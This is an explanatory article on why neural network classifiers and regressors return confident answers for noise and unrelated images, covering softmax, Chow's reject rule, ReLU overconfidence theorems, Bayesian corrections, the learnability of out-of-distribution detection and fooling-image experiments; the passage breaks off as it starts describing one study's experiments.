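# Why neural networks answer when given meaningless inputs, and how such inputs can be detected

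## What classifiers and regressors compute, and why they always answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on examples whose correct answers they know. Many networks are classifiers or regressors. A classifier picks one category from a fixed list, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. A regressor returns a quantity, such as a person's age. Either can be very accurate on inputs that resemble its training examples, but it will also return an answer for inputs unrelated to its task. The study of how to recognise such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In-distribution inputs are of the same kind as the training data, while OOD inputs come from a different source.

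To estimate brain age, researchers train a network on brain scans of healthy people, paired with those people's ages, and then run it on new scans. An estimate well above the person's real age may point to poor brain health. If someone replaces the scan with an array of random numbers of the same size, the network still returns an age, perhaps 54.3 years, in the usual format and with no warning. No age would be correct, since the image contains no brain. We call such noise a meaningless input, which is an OOD input for which the question has no correct answer. In a clinic, a broken sensor or a mislabelled file can produce a similar input by accident. Medical software does not automatically guard against this. In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) found that a prize-winning network for hand X-rays returned an age for every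 photo of a flower, car or house.

### From pixels to an age or a class

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A network passes this array through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The next layer does the same with the resulting numbers. Training changes the weights and constants but not these steps. Multiplication, addition and comparison with zero work on any numbers, so the network produces an output for any array of the right size, however strange the image.

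A neural network also answers when an input is far from its training examples. Barbu and Mou (2021) point out in *The Compact Support Neural Network* that a standard unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary, however far away, because its formula sets no limit on distance.

In a regressor, the last layer produces the answer directly. The network in *Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination* takes an X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels, reduces it to 2,048 numbers that summarise its visual features, and passes these through layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 units to estimate an age. On 100 test X-rays, its estimates differed from the reference ages by 0.68 years on average. A similar network in *Report of clinical bone age assessment using deep learning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ends in a single unit whose output cannot go below zero. This network outputs only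 an estimated age, with nothing to indicate whether the image was a hand.

A classifier's last layer instead produces one raw score, or logit, for each class on its list. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)),

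where exp(z) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Take a classifier for cats, dogs and horses, and an image with logits 6, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and they add up to 413.5. Dividing each by the total gives 0.976 for cat, 0.018 for dog and 0.007 for horse. The largest of these, 0.976, is the classifier's confidence.

Because of the division, the probabilities of cat, dog and horse sum to one whatever the image shows, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The division also discards information. Subtracting 10 from every logit, to get −4, −8 and −9, leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor. So a picture that fits the cat class badly, and the other two classes even worse, can get the same 0.976 as a clear photograph of a cat. The confidence, which is the largest of the three probabilities,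 also can't fall below a third, because they sum to one. Even a probability of a third for each class means only that the three animals are equally likely, not that the image shows no animal.

Some regressors use softmax too. The benchmark paper *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) examines a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network assigns a softmax weight to each age from 0 to 100 and outputs the weighted average, so its estimate must lie between 0 and 100. If all the weights were equal, the estimate would be 50, an ordinary age.

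### What training leaves out

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For classifiers, the usual loss on one example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. If the image with logits 6, 2 and 1 shows a cat, the loss is about 0.025. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 4.02, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the dog's probability.

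For brain age, *SynthBA* (2024) uses the absolute difference between the real and estimated ages. A program generates its synthetic training images from maps of healthy people's brain tissue and varies the contrast at random, so that the network relies on the brain's structure and not on one scanner's settings. These images vary much more than those from one hospital would, but each still depicts a brain with a known age.

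In both cases the total loss is a sum over labelled, valid examples. An image of noise contributes no term to the sum, so the loss is the same whether the network returns 54.3, 12 or 90 for it. Adding noise images to the training set would not fix this by itself, because the loss compares each output with a correct age, and noise has none. The designer would have to change the task, for instance by adding an output for "not a brain scan".

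The network's output for noise is then a by-product of weights fitted to other inputs, but it need not be erratic. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a brain-age network trained with an absolute-error loss, the best such guess is the median age in the training set. If the network behaved this way, it would give noise a typical age, which is arguably worse than an absurd one because a reader would be less likely to notice the error. The same tendency is more helpful in classifiers, where it implies lower confidence on strange inputs and so some chance of detecting them.

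### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and meaningless inputs

People often say that a network "should have been uncertain" without saying about what. The phrase can describe at least three situations, which need different remedies.

An ambiguous input is valid and familiar, but does not contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, if the brains of two people aged 58 and 66 look alike, no network can predict both ages correctly from the scans alone. An unfamiliar input is valid but of a kind that training did not cover, such as a scan from a new type of scanner, or a child's scan for a network trained on adults. The child still has an age, and the network may predict it correctly. A meaningless input, such as noise, has no correct answer.

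Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the data and remains however many examples one collects, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. The look-alike brains are a case of aleatoric uncertainty. *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality* handles it by having the network output a mean and a variance instead of a single age. The child's scan is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which training on children's scans would reduce. Researchers usually classify noise as a case of epistemic uncertainty too, although it fits poorly because there is no unknown age for more data to reveal.

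The literature on declining to answer has a similar gap. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates "ambiguity rejection", for regions where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and answer, from "novelty rejection", for inputs too unlike the training examples. Ambiguity here is slightly broader than aleatoric uncertainty because it also covers models too simple for the task, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, which more data would not fix either. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) lists overlapping classes and wrong labels as sources of ambiguity, and changed conditions and rare cases as sources of novelty, but in all four the input has a true label.

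The formal definition also assumes that every input has a true answer. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a perfect rejector as one that measures the distance between the model's prediction and the true answer, and declines when the distance exceeds a tolerance. This distance exists for an unfamiliar scan, though nobody knows it in advance, but not for noise, which has no true answer. Declining an unfamiliar but valid scan therefore sometimes throws away a good estimate, which never happens with noise.

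### Chow's rule, and what it takes for granted

The classic rule for declining to answer comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who in 1957 was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Smudged printing made some characters hard to tell apart, and an undetected misreading was usually much worse than sending a character back for a person to check. In his paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow assigned a loss to each outcome and looked for the decision with the lowest expected loss.

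Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error, and d for declining, where d is between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has probability p, predicting it has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore decline when 1 − p is greater than d, that is, when p is below 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and d = 0.2, in which the classifier predicts the positive class if its probability is above 0.8, predicts the negative class if that probability is below 0.2, and declines in between. The decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

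Lowering d, the penalty for declining, leads to more declined inputs and fewer errors among the rest. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the rejection rate and the error rate. No other rule does better, provided that the probabilities are correct.

This is the right behavior for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a smudge has probability 0.55 of being a 3 and 0.45 of being an 8. Answering "3" for such smudges is wrong 45% of the time, so with d = 0.2, declining clearly has a lower expected loss.

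The proviso about the probabilities lets meaningless inputs through. Dalitz, writing about rejection in a different kind of classifier, notes that Chow assumed all classes and probabilities were known beforehand. In Chow's 1957 formula, the machine calculates, for each character, how likely the observed signal would be if that character were on the cheque. It weights this likelihood by how common the character is, then compares the largest result with the sum of them all. Because only this ratio matters, the rule can accept a signal that no character plausibly produced. Suppose two characters are equally common, and a signal's likelihood is 10⁻⁴⁰ under one and 10⁻⁴² under the other. The first character gets a probability of about 0.99, and the rule accepts it. If no character could have produced the signal, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and Chow excludes such signals before starting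 his proof. That was reasonable for a machine that reads only cheques, but a network that accepts any image file has no guarantee that its input came from one of the classes it knows.

For modern classifiers, the true probabilities are unknown. The common practice, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes, is to plug estimates into Chow's formula, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal once those estimates contain errors. How far one can trust the estimates depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of about 0.9 are classified correctly. Calibration is defined over a collection of inputs, so good calibration on valid photographs implies nothing about noise. Every answer to a meaningless input is wrong, so the correct confidence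 would be zero, but the largest softmax probability over three classes is always at least a third. If noise happens to produce the logits 6, 2 and 1, Chow's rule estimates the expected loss from answering as 0.024, and the classifier answers unless d is smaller than that, even though the true expected loss is 1.

### Measuring how well a detector works

A designer can also add a separate check on the input. This is one form of OOD detector, a rule that scores each input and rejects it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes BoneXpert, a program for hand X-rays whose built-in check rejects about 0.4% of images. Such checks can miss inputs they should reject. An earlier version of BoneXpert did not cover the youngest children, and it rejected most but not all of their X-rays.

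Researchers mostly report two measures of how often a detector misses. One is the AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Suppose four valid scans get unusualness scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and three noise images get 3, 6 and 7. The noise image has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a scan and a noise image, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. Random guessing gets 50%. OpenOOD v1.5 tried three simple detectors on the face-age network, using photographs of textures and places. For each set of photographs, at least one detector beat chance by about ten points. That is a weak result, since a person could see at a glance that the photographs contain no faces.

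FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so a lower value is better. For example, if a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 valid scans and 300 of 1,000 OOD images at the same threshold, its FPR95 is 30%.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95s. A detector that ranks 80% of OOD images above every valid scan but cannot distinguish the other 20% from valid scans has an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 19%. A detector whose scores for valid scans and OOD images follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width can also have an AUROC of 90%, but its FPR95 would be about 43%.

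## Mathematical results on confidence far from the training data

A simple way to look for OOD inputs is to check whether the network's confidence is low. However, mathematicians have shown that for one common family of networks, confidence almost always rises towards 100% extremely far from the training data. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), the standard units described earlier that replace negative sums with zero.

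### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

With a single input x, the graph of a ReLU is a line with one bend. For example, max(0, x − 1) is zero until x reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Adding several such lines gives a line with several bends, and passing the sum through another ReLU can change where the bends are but keeps the pieces between them straight. A network with any number of these layers therefore has a piecewise linear output, meaning its graph consists of straight pieces joined at corners.

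For an image, the pieces are regions in a space with one dimension per pixel. Each unit is either on, so that it passes its sum to the next layer, or off, so that it outputs zero. While no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, and the whole calculation collapses into one formula,

f(x) = Vx + a,

where x is the list of pixel values, V is a table of weights with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. When x crosses into another region, some unit switches, and V and a change. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explain that the formula also covers convolutional and residual layers and average or max pooling, and so many image classifiers.

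The number of regions is finite, because N units have at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns. Each region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

### What happens when someone scales an input

Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any image x, the softmax confidence of a ReLU network on the scaled image αx tends to 1 as α grows. Increasing α multiplies every pixel value by a larger factor, which moves the input along a straight line away from the all-zero image. Within each of finitely many regions of input space, the network's outputs before the softmax are an affine function Vx + a, and the theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region.

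The proof uses the fact that regions are convex, so a ray that leaves a region can never come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves, and from then on a single V and a single a apply. The logit of class k is then αsₖ + aₖ, where the slope sₖ is the sum of the original pixel values weighted by row k of V. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest slope and every other logit grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so this class's probability tends to 1.

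The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest slope. Identical rows could produce a tie for every image in a region, so the theorem excludes them. When the rows differ, only exceptional images produce ties, so the theorem holds for "almost any" image.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows the effect. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 3), and its logits are 2 for class A and 2h₁ − 1.5h₂ for class B. Suppose all training examples lie between 0 and 4, with class A at the low end and class B at the high end.

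| Input x | Logit of A | Logit of B | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | A | 0.881 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | tie | 0.500 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 | B | 0.924 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.5 | B | 0.996 |
| 20 | 2 | 12.5 | B | 0.99997 |

Above x = 3, both units are on and the logit of B is 0.5x + 2.5. The network is more confident at x = 20, where it had no training examples, than anywhere in its training range. Below zero, both units are off and both logits are constant, so the two rows of V are identical and the theorem does not apply. Confidence stays at 0.881 however negative x becomes. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant.

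Adjusting the softmax does not help. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant. With a constant of 10, the confidence at x = 20 drops to 0.74, but at x = 200 it is above 0.9999 again. Chow's rule, which rejects inputs whose confidence is below a threshold, also fails because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1. An extra output for "none of these" adds one more row to V, and it has the largest logit only on the rays where its slope is the largest.

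Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, behave differently. Their units respond less the farther an input is from particular training examples. Far from all of them, the responses approach zero, so all logits become nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. The paper gives a formula for the distance at which this happens. With ten classes and typical-looking constants (a decay rate of 1 and weight differences that add up to 10), every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest example.

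### The same ray for a regressor

The first half of the proof applies unchanged to a regressor, which has one output instead of one per class. Once the ray is in its final region, the output is αs + a, so it rises or falls at a constant rate as α grows. If a brain-age network outputs 46 + 8α there, it predicts 86 years at α = 5 and 846 years at α = 100. With a negative slope, the predicted age would eventually fall below zero.

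*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) strengthens this result for trained two-layer ReLU networks by showing that their predictions quickly approach a straight line outside the range of the training data. Such a network can therefore be right far from the training data only if the true answer also changes almost linearly there. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on linear relationships extrapolated well.

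A final layer that limits the output prevents absurd age estimates but still allows meaningless ones. Suppose an age regressor outputs a softmax-weighted average of the ages from 0 to 100. If the layers before the softmax form a ReLU network, the theorem implies that the weight concentrates on a single age, so the estimate approaches a whole number such as 37.

### Pixel limits, other activations and normalisation

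Software usually stores brightness as a number between 0 and 1, so every possible image, including noise, lies inside a box that the ray soon leaves. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply inside this box. They therefore tested networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For each of 10,000 random-noise images, they looked for the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence.

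The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network, 28.1 for house numbers, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The researchers then clipped the scaled images back into the box by setting every value above 1 to 1. Each of the four networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the images are mostly white with scattered specks.

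Networks can therefore give confident answers to meaningless images within the normal pixel range, but the theorem does not guarantee this, and less extreme noise can produce much lower confidence. On smoothed noise within that range, the digit network's average confidence was 46%, compared with 99% on digits. Training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise raised the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but enough scaling still produced that confidence.

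*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers networks that take a patient's data and time as inputs, and time has no natural upper limit. If only time grows, the other inputs act as constants in the first layer, and the theorem applies to the network as a function of time alone. In the paper's experiments, predictions settled into their long-run form only a few years beyond the times in the available data, so an ordinary forecast can be far enough from the data to take that form.

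Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth curve such as the GELU, which is close to zero for very negative sums and close to a straight line for large positive ones. These networks have no exactly linear regions, so the proof does not automatically apply to them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens on one side. This is probably because a network also contains units with negative weights, which grow where the others go to zero.

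Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values from each of them and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change the result. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that all later layers, including the logits, then stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation doesn't keep the logits bounded. After training, it subtracts and divides by fixed numbers computed from the training data, so an extreme input stays extreme. Even with bounded logits, confidence can be very high. With two classes, a difference of 10 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.99995.

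Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a regression version for infinitely wide networks trained until they stop improving. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for every training set. The bound grows with the number of training examples, so for a network that predicts people's ages, it may be far above any human age. The guarantee also depends on which weights training produces, because other weights can fit the same data equally well and give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

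Ziomek and colleagues also tested ordinary finite networks. When they trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones, layer normalisation raised R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, from 0.31 to 0.50. On small proteins it made almost no difference (0.58 against about 0.60). Layer normalisation also improved age predictions from photographs of faces when one ethnicity category was left out of training. All these inputs had correct answers, and steadier extrapolation brought the predictions closer to them. Noise has no correct answer, so steadier extrapolation would only make the predicted age look more ordinary.

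The same analysis may explain why *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* found predictions drifting towards a constant instead of growing. Ziomek and colleagues' calculations suggest that the output of a wide ReLU network with very many inputs is almost constant at moderate input magnitudes and starts to grow only at larger ones. Most realistic OOD images would then fall in the range where the output is almost constant.

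### Bayesian networks and other ways to limit confidence

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem, and several groups have since proposed such changes. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) combines a ReLU classifier with models of how common different inputs are, and gives an explicit distance beyond which confidence is close to 1/K. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) joins a classifier to a separate detector and proves that confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data. Rashid and colleagues add an "OOD" class whose logit depends on the squares of the last layer's inputs, so that far enough from the training data this class almost always has the largest logit. If one of those last-layer inputs is 100, an ordinary logit with weight 2 is 200, but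 the OOD logit with weight 0.1 is 1,000.

Another approach is to account for uncertainty about the weights. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, while a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over the values and averages the resulting predictions. Far from the data, slightly different weights lead to very different logits, so averaging the predictions lowers the confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that for two classes it is enough to treat only the last layer this way.

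Their analysis uses a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the last layer's weights. If the logit has mean m and variance v, the confidence is approximately σ(|z|), with

z = m / √(1 + πv/8),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the two-class form of softmax. Along a ray, m eventually grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α². The square root of v therefore also grows in proportion to α, and z levels off.

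If a last layer has a single input φ and a weight with mean 2 and variance 1, its logit has mean m = 2φ and variance v = φ². At φ = 1, the Bayesian confidence is 0.845, compared with 0.881 for a fixed weight of 2. At φ = 10, it is 0.959, compared with 0.999999998 for the fixed weight. The Bayesian confidence never exceeds 0.961, however large φ becomes.

The general upper bound on the far-away confidence is σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. This bound is always below 1, but it can be too close to 1 to be useful. If the variance in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, the limit would equal 1 to thirteen decimal places. The bound also doesn't imply that confidence is lower on OOD inputs than on valid ones, which detection requires.

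Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the trained weights could move without fitting the data much worse. This requires no retraining. They tested the method on two CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart, with noise images scaled by 100 as OOD inputs. Average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50%, and the AUROC rose from 11% to 99.5%. Confidence on valid photographs also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The researchers had also used noise images to choose the Gaussian's width, which gave the method an advantage in this test.

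The proof covers only two classes, and experiments show that the method can fail with more. With ten classes of digits and noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method was still 99.9% confident on the noise. Its AUROC was 9.6%, which means that it usually ranked noise as more normal than real digits. A version that treats the weights in all layers as uncertain, which needs more computation, lowered confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 97.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, the last-layer method was only 17.4% confident on scaled noise.

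*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, closes this gap in theory. It adds to each logit a random component whose variance is negligible near the training data but grows as α³ far from it. The mean still grows as α, so z shrinks roughly as 1/√α, and confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K. The guarantee again concerns the limit along a ray, and OOD images inside the pixel box may be far from that limit.

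### When OOD detection can be learned at all

Perhaps a quite different method could detect every kind of OOD input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, examines what any method can achieve if it trains only on valid examples. It defines OOD detection as learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector, at a guaranteed rate, as the number of examples grows. The same rate must hold for every pair of valid and OOD sources in a specified collection.

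If the collection includes every possible pair of sources, detection is not learnable, because the two sources can overlap. Suppose 10% of valid scans are so blurred that they look exactly like the output of a broken scanner. Whether a detector should accept such images depends on how often the broken scanner's images occur, which cannot be learned from valid examples, however many there are.

OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when valid and OOD inputs don't overlap. After training on 1,000 scans, a detector may receive one of an unfamiliar kind. The training data can't show whether this is a rare valid kind that the sample missed or an OOD input, and no detector can be right in both cases. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable without overlap if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors has limited flexibility, as neural networks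 of a fixed size do. They proved similar results for AUROC, so the problem is not just choosing a threshold.

For neural networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible versions. But the detector must then be flexible enough to represent almost any division of those images into accepted and rejected ones, so the positive result is of little practical use.

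*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) traces the theory of learning from valid examples alone to work by Natarajan in 1987 and notes that OOD detection with one valid class is a version of this problem. The paper places some OOD results closer to a weaker notion of learning, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the case at hand.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, used this weaker notion to revise the picture. Even by this standard, and with no limit on the detector's flexibility, they showed that the absence of overlap is not sufficient, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But several further assumptions do make detection learnable:

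| Assumption about valid and OOD inputs | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the case? | Learnable with one sample size for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if valid inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two sources has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and valid inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
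| As above, and valid inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

If there is a gap between valid and OOD inputs, a detector can accept any input within τ of some training example and reject the rest. This never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer valid inputs as the number of examples grows. But it could need an enormous number of examples. Dividing the range of each of 784 pixels in half creates 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 10²³⁶, so the method is practical only if valid images occupy a tiny part of the input space.

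These results are fairly encouraging for detecting noise. A random array is very unlikely to come close to a brain scan, so the assumption of a gap between the two is reasonable. Fang and colleagues also conclude that far OOD inputs are detectable under suitable conditions. Near OOD inputs may overlap with valid ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is feasible. The gap must also exist in whatever the detector measures. If a network turns a noise image and a valid scan into the same internal numbers, no detector that uses only those numbers can separate them.

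A detector could adjust its threshold using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that this also has a limit. Suppose a threshold rejects the most unusual 5% of valid scans, and then 10% of incoming images are OOD, with unusualness scores distributed like those of the rejected scans. The share of images above the threshold rises to 14.5%. A change in the scanner could raise the scores of valid scans so that the overall distribution looks the same, and without labels nobody could tell the two situations apart. To keep rejecting only 5% of valid scans after the scanner change, the detector would need a higher threshold. If the change in scores came from OOD images instead, that higher threshold would catch only about 34% of them, whereas the original would catch them all.

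## Experiments with noise and unrecognisable images

The confidence theorem for ReLU networks concerns inputs extremely far from the training data, so experiments are needed to find out how networks treat noise with ordinary pixel values. Some researchers search for meaningless images that a particular network classifies confidently, which can show that such images exist. Others choose their images without looking at the network's output. Only this second method can show how often a source of meaningless images, such as a broken sensor, would produce images that the network classifies confidently.

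### Images evolved to fool a classifier

The best-known search used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the improvements. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) stored the best image found so far for each class. At each step, the algorithm altered a stored image at random and fed the result to the network. The new image replaced the stored image for any class to which the network now gave a higher probability.

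They ran this search on two networks. LeNet is a small network that classifies handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection. They built the images in two ways. One method started from random noise and changed pixel values independently, so the results looked like television static. The other used a small evolving network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

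After 200 generations of evolution, LeNet's median confidence was 99.99% on both static and patterned images, none of which looked like digits. AlexNet was much harder to fool with static. Even after 20,000 generations, its median confidence across classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. Unrecognisable patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the 86.7% median for real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Its median for all real photographs was 60.3%.

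Many patterns did contain some feature of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Some repeated the same element many times, and deleting a few copies often slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network relies on local features more than on how an object's parts fit together. They also suggested a geometric explanation. A classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A search can find points deep inside that region but far from any photograph.

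Some of these images also fooled networks that were not used in the search. AlexNet, which has a different design from GoogLeNet, gave 20.7% of the patterned images evolved on GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did. Averaging the outputs of three networks did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images for 231 of the 1,000 classes that the three networks classified with an average confidence of at least 90%.

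To make networks harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class. With LeNet, they repeated this through 15 successive networks, but a new search for fooling images still reached a median confidence of 99.15% on the last one. With AlexNet, a single round reduced the median confidence on patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that networks learn to tell such patterns from photographs more easily than from digits.

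### Noise that nobody selected

Suppose one noise image in a million gets a confidence above 99%. A test on 10,000 random images would have about a 1% chance of including such an image. A search could still find one within a few thousand steps, because it builds on each small increase in confidence. A successful search therefore matters most if someone might attack the system deliberately, and it gives little idea of how the network treats accidental noise.

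Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested unselected inputs. Their digit classifier had three layers of 256 units. They used a much deeper residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They tested the networks on real images from other collections and on two kinds of noise: Gaussian, with pixel values drawn from a bell curve, and uniform, with every value in a range equally likely. The AUROC here measures how well low confidence identifies unusual inputs.

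| Training data | Test inputs | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Digits | Typeface letters | 92% | 85% |
| Digits | Greyscale photographs | 87% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |

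The digit network was more confident on Gaussian noise (91%) than on the real digits it misclassified (86%). But the AUROCs are fairly high, because the networks were usually even more confident on real digits and valid photographs. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore concluded that confidence is misleading as a probability of being right but useful for ranking inputs.

One explanation for the high confidence values is the exponential function in the softmax. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds each of the other nine by 4.5 gives a confidence of 91%. With 100 classes, a lead of 5.8 over each of the others gives 77%. Noise doesn't have to resemble any class closely to produce such a lead. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found that untrained networks are also overconfident on noise and favour particular classes, so training isn't the only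 cause.

The kind of noise also matters, so digit classifiers are not always confident on noise. Hein and colleagues' digit network had an average confidence of only 46% on smoothed noise, about half the confidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured for a different digit network on Gaussian noise.

Dupont (2018), in *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model*, trained a digit classifier that was right on about 98% of test digits, then gave it a small greyscale picture of a chicken. The classifier labelled the chicken a 5 with 99.9% confidence, which was higher than its confidence for many real 5s.

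One chicken picture could be an exception, so Dupont also ran 10,000 pictures of clothing through the network. Its confidence was above 75% on 88.9% of them and above 99% on 63.4%, so a rule that accepted only predictions above 99% would still have assigned a digit to almost two thirds of the clothes. Nobody had chosen these pictures for their effect on the network, so the result is evidence of how often it makes such errors, at least on clothing. However, pictures of clothing and digits both show a light shape on a dark background, with clear edges that a digit network can respond to.

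### The drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur, Tomlin and Levine found a contrary tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained convolutional networks on images and a small transformer on text, using eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, household objects, skin lesions, faces labelled with ages, and Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as corrupted photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, and skin images from other countries.

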